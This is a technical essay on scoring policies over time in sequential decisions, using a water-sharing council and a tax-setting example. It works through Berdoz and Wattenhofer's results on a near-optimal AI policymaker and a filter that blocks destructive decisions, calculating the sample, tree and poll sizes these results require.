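| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.3 | tankers |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 2.063 | 2.045 | tankers |

Even the discounted sum gives no stable answer, because raising γ from 0.9 to 0.92 puts the pipe ahead.

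All four rules appear in *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023), which studies fairness in sequences of decisions. In its example, two countries each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. Either both get 10,000 a month, or one country gets its whole supply in the first two months and the other has to wait. Both schedules end in the same state, but a monthly assessment favours the even one. The paper also points out that people may want favourable treatment in one month to make up for an injustice in another. A single fairness score for each month can't easily express this, because it doesn't show who was disadvantaged.

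Water planners encounter the problem when they measure a plan's *robustness*, which is how well it performs across several plausible futures. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) reports that different measures can rank the same plans differently. It sets out the conditions under which the measures agree or disagree, and tests them on cases in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands.

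### Adding a record of the past

The choice of rule also affects how much computation is needed, though all four rules are easy to compute for a single known path. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that many such rules can be computed one step at a time, as the discounted sum can. For example, the minimum of a path's scores is the smaller of the first score and the minimum of the rest.

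The minimum is harder to compute when chance is involved. Suppose that equity is 0.6 this month and will be either 0.9 or 0.3 next month, with equal probability. The minimum over both months is then either 0.6 or 0.3, which averages 0.45. A program that averages next month's two possible scores first gets 0.6 for that month, so it wrongly computes a minimum of 0.6. According to Tang and colleagues, a method published in 2006 made the corresponding mistake with the maximum.

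The remedy is to add the worst score so far to the state. The council may also need this record to choose well. Suppose the first month's equity was either 0.8 or 0.3, with equal probability, and the reservoir, the truck and the villages are in the same condition either way. A safe plan gives 0.5 next month, while a risky plan gives 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. If the first month's equity was 0.8, the expected minimum over the two months is 0.64 with the risky plan and 0.5 with the safe one. If it was 0.3, the expected minimum is 0.24 with the risky plan and 0.3 with the safe one. A council that chooses according to the first month's score gets 0.47 on average, while a council without a record can get at most 0.44. A council that maximized mean equity would take the risky plan in both cases and wouldn't need a record.

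Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-step example of the same kind and list what to add to the state for several rules. The list below covers the rules that matter here:

| What the score depends on | What to add to the state |
|---|---|
| Last state, after a fixed number of steps | nothing |
| Discounted sum | nothing |
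| Mean over a fixed number of steps | nothing |
| Mean over paths of different lengths | the number of steps and the total so far |
| Minimum | the worst score so far |
| Whether equity ever fell below 0.7 | one yes-or-no fact |
| Whether water use stays within a budget | the amount used so far |

The first three rows need no addition because the backward procedure already counts the remaining steps.

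*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, a preliminary paper from 2017, states the practical problem well. The state should be enriched as little as possible, because the number of states largely determines how much computation most solution methods need. For learning, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort each village's water into seven levels, so with five truck positions and five possible loads there are at most about 60,000 states. Recording whether equity ever fell below 0.7 doubles this number, and recording the worst score to one decimal place multiplies it by at most 11. A full record of how much water each village received adds far more states. If the truck delivers up to 3 million litres in units of 15,000, there are about 70 million possible records and more than four trillion enlarged states.

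A small change to the question can put it in a different complexity class. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) notes that a planner can minimise expected total cost in polynomial time, but that finding out whether the total stays within a budget with at least a given probability is PP-complete, even if there are no decisions left to make and the process has no loops. With decisions and loops, it is EXP-complete. The problem is hard because the total can take an enormous number of values. If 300 villages each draw a different power of two in litres, or nothing, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible totals. In the tanker case, the total delivered has only 201 possible values, so adding it to the state keeps the computation manageable. *R2L* (2025) similarly adds the amount still missing to the state to maximise the probability that a total reaches a target.

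### Forgetting old shortages

Records of what each person received grow with time and with the number of people. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose letting old entries fade. At each step, the record for each person becomes

$$Z_t=\gamma_p Z_{t-1}+u_t$$

where u is what the person has just received and γ with index p is a discount factor for the past. If u is at most 1, Z never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), however long the process lasts.

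In Kumar and Yeoh's experiment, a program repeatedly gave two items to two people from a group of ten. Two members of the group consistently benefited more from the items than the others. With a complete record, the program learned to share fairly over runs of up to about 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, it did no better than a program with no record, while programs with a fading record kept inequality low. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to the growing number of states. But after 10,000 steps, a complete record in units of 0.1 has 10⁵⁰ possible values for ten people, and a fading one with γₚ at 0.99 still has about 10³⁰. Both are too many to list, so the failure may be due more to the ever larger numbers that the neural network had to process.

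Fading also changes what the score means, because with γₚ at 0.9, a shortage counts for half as much after about seven steps. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people discount distant events when they judge fairness, but people whose village had no water last summer may not discount that shortage.

A record also helps only if somebody keeps it up to date. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent whose policy depends on past scores still needs those scores after training ends. Their example can be adapted to two villages sharing water. Chance sends 4 units to one village, the agent then sends 4 units to either, and the score is the smaller village total. An agent that knows where the first delivery went always scores 4, and one that doesn't know averages 2. If the villages have no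 meters, the agent can't know, and a plan that reliably gives each village 3 units is better, so the best policy depends on what the council will be able to measure.

### Which futures count, and how much

The council also has to decide how to weight different trajectories. Suppose the pipe now has a mean equity of 0.8 if the rains return and 0.3 if they don't, while the tankers have 0.6 and 0.56. With equal weights, as in the formula of Sierra and colleagues, the tankers score higher, 0.58 to 0.55. If the council instead uses a forecast that gives the rains a probability of 0.8, the pipe scores higher, 0.70 to 0.59. If it compares only the worst cases, the tankers score higher again, 0.56 to 0.3.

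The pipe scores higher if the probability of rain is above about 57 per cent. If one climate model predicts 50 per cent and another 65, the council gets opposite answers, and more rollouts won't show which model is right. In a 2017 presentation on robustness metrics, McPhail and colleagues describe planning in which nobody knows the relative likelihood of the futures. A worst-case score avoids probabilities, but somebody must still decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If the list includes a future in which the reservoir fails and both policies score 0, their worst-case scores tie.

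### Which facts enter the state

A score can only reflect facts that the state contains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone in a village has equal access to its water, so a street with a broken pipe doesn't affect the equity score. The state also doesn't show which village went short last week. For learning, they group amounts of water into levels. With their settings, each middle level seems to cover 115 litres, so the learned table treats villages with 5 and 110 litres per person alike, even though the Spanish rules they cite set a minimum objective of 100 litres per person per day.

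Including streets, households or past shortages would make the score more faithful but also increase the number of states. A modeller who leaves out a fact to save computing time is also deciding that it won't affect the score.

### Who should choose

These are value judgments, and a faster computer would not settle them. In the example of the pipe and the tankers, the council knows both trajectories exactly but still has to decide whether to accept two bad months in exchange for two good ones. Alamdari and colleagues call the definition of fairness a design choice with normative and political implications. *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based simulation for policy-making*, which draws its examples from water policy, likewise treats the choice of values in a model as an ethical matter.

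*Balancing Efficiency and Inequality in a Non-Linear Multi-Regional Water Allocation Optimization Model* compares an economically efficient allocation with existing drought plans and finds that it brings substantial economic gains but greater inequality. A programmer who told the system to maximise output would have chosen efficiency over equality without telling anyone.

Legislators have settled some of these questions, for example by giving towns priority over irrigation. Whoever is accountable to the residents for the result should decide the rest. Goldin Marcovich held a workshop as part of a project on sharing water in Guadalajara, Mexico, where a drought in 2020 helped to shut down a dam. The participants, who included the distribution directors of the state and the water utility, worked on a specific case as water operators and on the general case as policy architects. Residents would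 have an even stronger claim to take part, since they bear the shortages.

A program can still narrow the choice by scoring every candidate policy under several rules, forecasts and descriptions of the state, then discarding any policy that another one beats on all of them. If only one policy remains, the council doesn't need to agree on a definition, but in this case both the pipe and the tankers remain.

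## An artificial agent that sets policy for a society

Berdoz and Wattenhofer set a much harder task than the drought council's comparison of two policies. They want an agent that provably achieves expected discounted welfare close to the best any policy could achieve, in a society with any number of states. They prove that such an agent exists, given an accurate enough world model. The proof describes the agent step by step, with formulas for how much it has to simulate and how many people it has to poll. Putting ordinary numbers into those formulas shows which part of the task is resource-intensive.

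### From each resident's satisfaction to one number

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call their model a *social Markov decision process*. It is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the reward for an action is the expected welfare of the next state. Each resident i has a *utility* uᵢ(s), a number for how satisfied that person is with state s, and a *power mean* combines the utilities of all N residents:

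$$W_q(s)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(s)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

The lower q is, the more the least satisfied residents count. Suppose three residents have utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1:

| q | Welfare function | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | highest utility | 0.9 |
| 1 | average | 0.6 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 0.42 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 0.24 |
| −∞ | lowest utility | 0.1 |

For q = 0 and q = ±∞, the table gives the limit of the formula. If all three residents had 0.5 instead, welfare would be 0.5 for every q. The first state therefore has higher welfare than the second under the average, but lower welfare under the geometric mean.

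A society can't choose q freely, because some choices rely on comparisons between people that may be meaningless. Berdoz and Wattenhofer take the following correspondence from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions:

| What one can compare between residents | Permitted welfare functions |
|---|---|
| nothing | none |
| who is better off | lowest or highest utility |
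| the sizes of gains and losses | average |
| both of these | lowest, highest or average |
| ratios, such as "Bob is twice as satisfied as Alice" | any power mean |

The table covers methods that work for any combination of utilities, rank two states without regard to other states, respect unanimous preferences and treat all residents alike. Its first row is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem.

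With this W, expected discounted welfare is still an average over all trajectories, which discounting and sampling make manageable.

### Near the best policy, with high probability

A policy π is *probably approximately aligned* if, for any given state s, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)\geq\max_{\pi'}\mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s)-\varepsilon$$

The name comes from *probably approximately correct* learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It includes "probably" because the agent relies on random simulations and a random sample of residents, either of which could mislead it.

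Suppose a council has two possible tax rates, utilities run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9. Scores then run from 0 to 10. The council wants an agent whose score is within 1 of the best possible, with a failure probability of 0.05.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a policy *computable* if the number of simulations and ballots it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. They distinguish this from an *efficient* policy, for which that number grows only polynomially as the tolerances shrink, and they don't claim that their policies are efficient. A policy can be computable in their sense and still need more steps than any computer could perform.

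### A tree of simulated futures

The agent uses an adapted form of *sparse sampling*, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) presented in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. From the town's present state, the agent simulates C possible next years at each tax rate, which produces 2C states. It repeats this from each new state until it reaches a depth of H years.

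The agent then works backward through this tree, as in the repeated game. States at the bottom have an estimate of 0. In each state above them, the agent computes an estimate for each rate: the average welfare of the C simulated next states plus γ times the average of those states' estimates. It keeps the higher result as the state's estimate. At the top, the agent picks the rate with the higher estimate. A year later, it observes the new state and grows a new tree.

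For example, let C be 2. At 20 per cent, the two simulated towns have welfare of 0.8 and 0.4 next year and estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 for the time after that. At 30 per cent, the welfare is 0.5 and 0.7 and the estimates are 0.9 and 0.7. Averaging over the two towns gives a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 1.095 for 20 per cent and 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.32 for 30 per cent, so the agent picks 30 per cent.

The complete tree might have billions of branches for each rate, and the sample leaves out nearly all of them. As Kearns and colleagues explain, a small sample may represent the possible next states very poorly but still give a good estimate of an average over them, and the agent needs only the average. C and H depend on the discount factor, the number of actions and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states, which may be infinite.

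The original algorithm assumes a perfect simulator and known rewards. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have neither, so they must also allow for errors in the world model and in the polls. They use a separate sample of K states to estimate next year's welfare at each node.

### Polling some of the residents

The agent polls n residents, chosen at random, about the simulated states. Berdoz and Wattenhofer limit the resulting error with the *Hoeffding–Serfling inequality*, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for samples in which nobody appears twice. If utilities lie between a and b, the probability that the average in the poll is off by ε or more is at most

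$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^{2}}{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)(b-a)^{2}}\right)$$

where m is the smaller of n and N − n. The factor 1 − n/N reduces the error as the poll covers more of the population.

For other power means, they replace 1/(b − a)² with a factor that depends on q and is often much smaller, so the bound calls for more people. In a population of ten million with utilities from 0.1 to 1, estimating the welfare of a single state to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes the following numbers (calculated here from their formulas):

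| Welfare function | Residents to poll |
|---|---|
| average | 14,900 |
| geometric mean | 98,800 |
| harmonic mean | 3.74 million |
| lowest utility | 9.5 million |

The lowest utility is hard to estimate from a poll because only one person may be in misery, and a poll of n of the N residents misses that person with probability 1 − n/N. In a society of ten million, even a poll of nine million would miss them one time in ten. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore exclude the lowest and the highest utility from their theorems. But if residents can tell only who is better off, these are the only two welfare functions allowed, so the theorems do not apply to such a society. A council could instead use the utility below which 1 per cent of residents fall, since a sample can estimate that well, but almost 100,000 people could then be in misery without affecting the score.

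The inequality also requires a random sample. In language model training, feedback comes from a small subset of evaluators, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the system then has to generalise to a broader population. No concentration bound covers that step if the evaluators differ systematically from the rest of that population.

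### The error from a wrong world model

Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the error of a world model p̂ by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the true probabilities p:

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\hat p(s')}$$

It is 0 if the model is exactly right and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen, such as a new epidemic, however accurate it is otherwise.

If the divergence is at most d, the model's prediction of any average differs from the truth by at most twice the range of the quantity times √(d/2). The paper uses a tighter limit for large d. Suppose the true probability of a good year for trade is 0.6, the model's estimate is 0.5, and welfare is 0.8 after a good year and 0.3 after a bad one. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020. The formula limits the error in expected welfare to about 0.10, and the actual error is 0.05.

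The existence theorem requires that, for every state and every action,

$$D(p\,\|\,\hat p)<\frac{\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{6}}{8(U_{\max}-U_{\min})^{2}}$$

For the council, this is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, about 1/160,000 of the divergence in the example. The model's estimate of the probability of good trade would have to be between 0.59976 and 0.60024. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability that precisely takes about 31 million observations of the same town at the same tax rate.

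If the condition only requires that a good enough model exists, it is always satisfied, because the true probabilities have a divergence of 0 from themselves. To be useful in practice, someone must have such a model and know that it is good enough. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that measuring the divergence exactly requires already knowing the true probabilities, and they suggest using a conservative estimate.

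The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Let t be the largest difference between the true and the modelled probability of any event. With scores from 0 to 10 and γ at 0.9, replacing the true probabilities with the model changes any policy's score by at most 100t. The policy that is best in the model therefore scores at most 200t below the policy that is best in reality. This gap is at most 1 if t is at most 0.005, so it would be enough to know the probability of good trade to within half a percentage point. That still takes about 74,000 observations, but it is far less strict than the theorem's condition. A council may need even less precision, because a model that is equally too optimistic about both tax rates still ranks them correctly.

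### What the theorem asks of one council

The remaining requirements are enormous even if the world model is perfect. The theorem has one more parameter, k, which is the number of successive decisions for which the agent's estimates must be good. Later decisions count for so little that the agent can get them wrong. With k at 100, the formulas give the following (these are calculations from the theorem, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer print no such example):

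| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Depth of the tree, H | 64 years |
| Samples for next year's welfare, K | 7.4 × 10⁸ for each rate at each node |
| Samples for later years, C | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ for each rate at each node |
| Nodes in the tree | roughly 10⁷⁰⁰ |
| Residents to poll, out of ten million | 9.93 million |

The welfare function here is the average, because the theorem allows utilities of 0 only for q = 1. (One line of the printed proof has K where the argument needs C, but the prescribed K is still large enough with these numbers.)

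These figures are so large because limiting the error in the final score to 1 requires limiting each error at each step to 0.00125. If every step is off by β, the errors in an estimate can add up to 10β over the years. An agent that relies on estimates with an error of e can lose 2e in a single decision, by overrating one action and underrating the other, and 20e over all its decisions. Dividing the remaining allowance equally among the four sources of error (the poll, the two sets of simulations and the cut-off at depth H) gives each 1/(10 × 20 × 4) = 0.00125.

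The agent must poll almost everyone because all the estimates in the tree also have to be accurate at the same time. Estimating a single state's average utility to within 0.00125 with 95 per cent confidence requires polling about 1.06 million residents, but the agent uses the same residents for every state in the tree.

Relaxing the requirements still leaves a very large tree. If the council accepts an error of 5, half the scale, the tree has about 10⁴⁶⁰ nodes. If it values each year half as much as the one before and accepts an error of a tenth of the scale, the tree has about 10⁵⁰ nodes. Demanding more confidence adds little to K, which rises by less than 1 per cent when the failure probability is cut from 0.05 to one in a million.

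Replacing the polls with known rewards and the imperfect model with a perfect simulator would not make the computation tractable either. Under those assumptions, the original theorem of Kearns and colleagues gives a tree of about 10⁸⁷⁰ nodes for the same error.

### Faster ways to search

Some of this computation is unavoidable. Kearns and colleagues prove a lower bound with a tree in which every sequence of yes-or-no decisions leads to a different end state. One end state, chosen at random, has a reward and the others have none. Each call to the simulator reveals only one step along one branch, so any algorithm that relies on the simulator alone needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls to find the reward, where H is the number of steps after which discounting has shrunk the reward to ε. With γ at 0.9 and an error ε of a tenth of the maximum reward, H is about 22 and 2ᴴ is about four million.

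A laptop can make four million calls, so the lower bound doesn't show that the council's task is hopeless. That bound is almost 700 orders of magnitude below the theorem's requirement. Kearns and colleagues called closing the gap between their own two bounds an important open problem.

They also suggest two shortcuts. An agent can draw fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors less harmful. By their analysis, this reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which for 10⁷⁰⁰ is still 10³⁵⁰. The agent can also merge nodes at the same depth that represent the same state, so that no level has more nodes than there are reachable states. In a town without chance events, each rate leads to a single next state, but choosing between two rates every year for 64 years still gives 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sequences.

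If the town has few enough states, the agent can do without a tree. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best possible method that samples every state and action needs a number of samples proportional to

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For the council this is about 2,000 samples per state, up to a constant. The tree of 10⁷⁰⁰ nodes is therefore the smaller task only if the town has more than about 10⁶⁹⁷ states, which takes over 2,300 yes-or-no facts. The town with 300 facts from earlier would be cheaper to solve state by state, though that too is far out of reach.

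Later planners improve on sparse sampling when the problem has a helpful structure. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) reports that sparse sampling needs at least 8 × 10⁹ simulator calls on a test problem with only five actions. Its own planner needs fewer calls when the best action is clearly better than the others, and in one comparison it used about a tenth as many as sparse sampling. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) gives the agent a bonus for spreading its choices over several actions. Its planner needs far fewer calls than sparse sampling when the bonus is large, but has no advantage when the bonus is small. For an agent that sets taxes, saving computing time this way would mean making partly random decisions, which few residents would want.

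The most promising idea is to let different branches share their samples. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one common set of next states for each year and uses it to judge every action in every current state, giving more weight to next states that the action makes likely. This removes the branching, so under suitable conditions the computation grows only polynomially with the horizon. One condition is *overlap*, meaning that the common set must cover the states each action is likely to lead to. The tree in the lower bound has no overlap, because no two decisions in it lead to the same state. Different tax rates may well lead to similar towns after one year, but nobody has shown that real societies satisfy the conditions. The paper tests the method on control problems such as a physical simulation.

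### Scoring one policy instead

Suppose the council already has a system and wants to know its score from the town's current state to within 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 rollouts of a hundred years each, or 18,500 simulated years in total, are enough for 95 per cent confidence, if the world model is right and someone can score the simulated states.

The poll is just as small if welfare is the average utility. For each rollout, the council can draw one resident at random to rate its hundred states. A random resident's total has the right average and lies between 0 and 10, so the same inequality applies and 185 residents are enough. The theorem for the near-best policy required 9.93 million residents, each of whom would have to rate more than 10⁷⁰⁰ simulated states.

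Neither calculation depends on the number of states, and both concern an average over all trajectories. By the argument above, finding the best policy requires the model to be only about twice as accurate as scoring a single policy does (200t instead of 100t). Nearly all of the extra work therefore comes from searching through policies that nobody has written down.

The council may still want to know the system's *shortfall*, the difference between its score and the best possible score. This is occasionally easy to bound. No score can exceed 10, so a system that scores 9.5 falls short by at most 0.5.

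Otherwise, the council can compare the system with a limited set of alternatives. For 1,000 written policies, about 2,100 rollouts each are enough to find one whose score is within 1 of the best on the list, again with 95 per cent confidence. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 1999) extends this to infinite classes of policies, even when the agent sees only part of the state. It proves that a finite amount of simulated data can be enough however many states there are, and that the amount grows linearly with the complexity of the class. The council can then learn how the system compares with policies of a particular kind, such as all rules that depend only on the treasury and the harvest, but a much better policy of another kind may still exist.

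### Ballots about whole societies

Whichever task the council chooses, somebody has to rate the simulated states, and each state describes the entire society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that people can observe and evaluate all of it, and they list this assumption as a limitation. A resident might know whether a 30 per cent tax would hurt their own household but have no idea how to rate a town in which 40 facts have changed. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest extending the analysis to processes that people observe only in part, where planning is usually harder.

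For a large tree, a program would have to predict most of the ratings from a small number of real ones. Developers train language models on human feedback in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns a score that predicts their choices. Halpern and colleagues explain that under ideal conditions this method ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking can conflict with every power mean, because it violates the condition that the ranking of two states must not depend on other states.

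Suppose that 55 per cent of residents prefer plan A to plan B and the rest prefer B, so A wins. Now add plan C, a slightly worse copy of B. Everybody prefers B to C. The 55 per cent who prefer A to B also prefer A to C, and the rest prefer C to A. The Borda score of A stays at 0.55, but that of B rises from 0.45 to (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, so B wins. Someone who writes many versions of the same plan can therefore change the result without changing anyone's preferences. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem especially natural for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

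Residents may also lie about their ratings. Suppose three residents rate plan A at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 and plan B at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average favours B, 0.63 to 0.47. If the first two exaggerate and report 1 for A and 0 for B, A wins 0.73 to 0.30. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list honesty among the properties a method could have, but they don't require it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for methods under which nobody gains by lying. One is to draw a resident at random and follow that person's preferences. A person's report then matters only if they are drawn, in which case telling the truth serves them best. Another is to hold a separate vote on each choice and count only which option each person prefers, so that exaggeration has no effect. The paper also shows how to maximise total welfare subject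 to a limit on the harm to any individual or group, which would protect the worst-off without making their utility the only objective. The results assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. They apply to separate choices, such as who should receive a kidney, and do not cover how one decision changes the options in later years.

### When preferences change

Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that the population and its preferences stay the same. The council's tree extends 64 years ahead, by which time many of the people polled would be dead and many of the people living under the policy would never have been polled.

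Preferences can also change in response to the policy, as might happen in the tax society, and which of two policies ranks higher can then depend on whether we use initial or later preferences. Suppose one policy gives welfare of 0.6 every year. A second gives 0.4 by today's preferences, but after five years people have grown used to it and rate it at 0.8. With γ at 0.9, the first policy scores 6. The second scores 4 if we use today's preferences throughout and 6.36 if we use the preferences people hold in each year.

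An agent that uses today's preferences would keep governing people by those preferences after they had changed. An agent that uses future preferences gets credit for changing them, and making people content with little might be easier than improving their lives. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention earlier work by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia, who treat the residents' preferences as the state and let them evolve with each decision. An agent can then plan for the change if it is known how preferences evolve, but this doesn't settle whether the change is good. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say it is unclear how to model changing preferences at all.

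### When residents anticipate the agent

In the model, the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. But people also act on what they expect the government to do later. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships observed under one policy may therefore not hold under another, an objection known as the *Lucas critique*.

Suppose that investors in the town can build a mill this year, and will do so if they expect next year's tax to be 20 per cent. Without the mill, next year's welfare is 0.4. With it, welfare is 0.7 if the tax stays at 20 per cent and 0.9 if the council raises it to 30 per cent and spends the money well. The council has always charged 20 per cent, so the investors have always built, and a world model fitted to this history predicts that they will build again. The best plan in the tree of simulated futures is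 then to wait for the mill and raise the tax, for a predicted welfare of 0.9. But if the investors anticipate the increase, they don't build, and welfare is 0.4. If the council could commit to 20 per cent in advance, they would build and welfare would be 0.7.

Better data from the same history wouldn't correct this mistake. If the investors judge by past tax rates, the modeller can add those rates to the state. But if they can read the agent's program and work out what it will do, their behaviour depends on the policy itself, so the transition probabilities differ between policies. Openness about the agent makes this more likely, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer think a society would distrust an artificial policymaker whose objective isn't clear in advance.

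Scoring a single policy is still possible, but it requires a model of how residents would react to that policy. Searching for the best policy requires a model of how they would react to every policy, including those no government has tried.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer don't discuss this problem, but they still consider their near-best policy unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions, because its only aim would be to maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They therefore propose using the same estimates for a weaker purpose, to stop another system from taking destructive decisions.

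## A filter that blocks destructive decisions

The filter works on a *black-box* policy, such as a language model that proposes a tax rate every year, so nobody needs to understand the policy's inner workings. It removes any rate that would lead the town to a *destructive* state, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe as one from which no policy can achieve an expected discounted welfare of at least ω. Residents may be happy in such a state for a while, for example if the council has just spent the whole treasury on refunds.

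A policy is *safe* if every action a that it might take in a state s satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{\pi'}\mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s')\right]\geq\omega$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here s′ is the state that follows a, and the average uses the true probabilities. As with the near-best policy, δ allows for unlucky simulations and polls.

### Deriving the threshold

Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected discounted welfare that the town can still get if it takes action a now. It consists of next year's expected welfare, r(s, a), and everything after that:

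$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{\pi'}\mathcal{W}^{\pi'}(s')\right]$$

An action therefore meets the floor exactly when Q* is at least γω + r(s, a). The filter knows neither Q* nor r. It estimates Q* with the same tree of simulated futures as the near-best policy, and it replaces r with the highest possible utility. If the estimate Q̂ is off by at most α, an action is certain to meet the floor when

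$$\hat Q(s,a)\geq\gamma\omega+U_{\max}+\alpha$$

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's theorem uses this test. For the earlier council with two tax rates, where scores run from 0 to 10, a floor of 5 gives a threshold of 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5, plus the margin α.

Replacing r with its maximum makes the test stricter than necessary. An action that brings welfare of 0.4 next year meets the floor if Q* is 4.9, but the filter requires 5.5. Comparing the floor with an estimate of the later years alone would avoid this.

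If the black-box policy chooses at random, the filter has to rescale the probabilities of the actions that remain. Suppose a policy picks 10, 20 and 30 per cent with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter removes 30 per cent. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.625 and 0.375. The formula that Berdoz and Wattenhofer print divides by one minus the sum, which would give impossible probabilities of 2.5 and 1.5. The misprint doesn't affect the theorem, because safety depends only on which actions remain possible.

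### What the margin pays for

If welfare is the average utility, the margin is

$$\alpha=\frac{2\Delta U\,d'}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\Delta U\sqrt{L}}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{nN}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2K}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2C}}\right)+\frac{\gamma^{H}\Delta U}{1-\gamma}$$

where ΔU is the range of the utilities and

$$d'=\sqrt{\min\{d/2,\;1-e^{-d}\}},\qquad L=\ln\frac{12\,(C|A|)^{H-1}}{\delta}$$

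Each part covers a different source of error:

| Part of the margin | Error that it covers |
|---|---|
| d′ | the world model's probabilities are wrong, with a divergence of up to d |
| n | only n of the N residents take part in the poll |
| K | the filter simulates only K versions of next year to estimate its welfare |
| C | it simulates only C versions of next year to estimate the later years |
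| L | all the estimates in the tree have to be good at the same time |
| γᴴ | the tree stops after H years |

More computation or a larger poll can shrink every part except the first, which only a better world model can reduce. In the council's case it has the following effect:

| Largest divergence | Error in a probability of 0.6 | Addition to the margin | Threshold, ignoring other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
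| 0.001 | 0.022 | 4.47 | 9.97 |
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 1.41 | 6.91 |
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 5.95 |

With a divergence of 0.001, the filter passes an action only if it leads to an almost perfect future. Yet a model that put the chance of good trade at 62 per cent when it was really 60 would be exceptionally accurate for economics. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the precision in the first row takes about 3,800 observations of the same town at the same tax rate, and the precision in the last row takes about 380,000.

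The paper's limit on the effect of a wrong model contains an unnecessary factor of 2, which doubles the first part of the margin. Without that factor, a divergence of 0.001 adds 2.24 and the threshold is 7.74, which some actions could meet.

A harder problem is that d is the largest divergence over all states and actions. Even if a model is excellent in ordinary years, its error in one rare kind of crisis can set the margin for every decision in every year. If the model overlooks a single possibility, d is infinite and the margin is at least 200, on a scale that ends at 10. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that an inaccurate model will leave few verifiably safe actions, and that at some point the policy will take no action at all.

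### Looking far enough ahead

The theorem holds for any values of H, K, C and n, so a council could run the filter on a laptop with a short look-ahead and a few samples, but the filter would then block every decision.

Stopping the look-ahead after H years makes it harder for an action to pass, because it adds 10 × 0.9ᴴ to the margin and leaves all later welfare out of the estimate, which therefore can't exceed 10 − 10 × 0.9ᴴ. With a look-ahead of 14 years, the highest possible estimate is 7.71 and the threshold is at least 7.79, so no action can pass even if the model and the samples are perfect. At 15 years, an action with a flawless future can just pass.

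Looking further ahead makes the tree grow exponentially again. Suppose that the world model is perfect, every resident votes, and the filter knows next year's welfare exactly, so that only C and H matter. With δ at 0.05, the smallest tree with which the filter can allow any action is 16 years deep and has about 10⁹⁷ nodes, with about 1.5 million samples for each rate at each node. Lowering the floor from 5 to 2 reduces the number of nodes only to about 10⁶¹. These figures are calculated from the theorem. The near-best policy needed about 10⁷⁰⁰ nodes, so the weaker goal takes far less computation but is still infeasible by this method.

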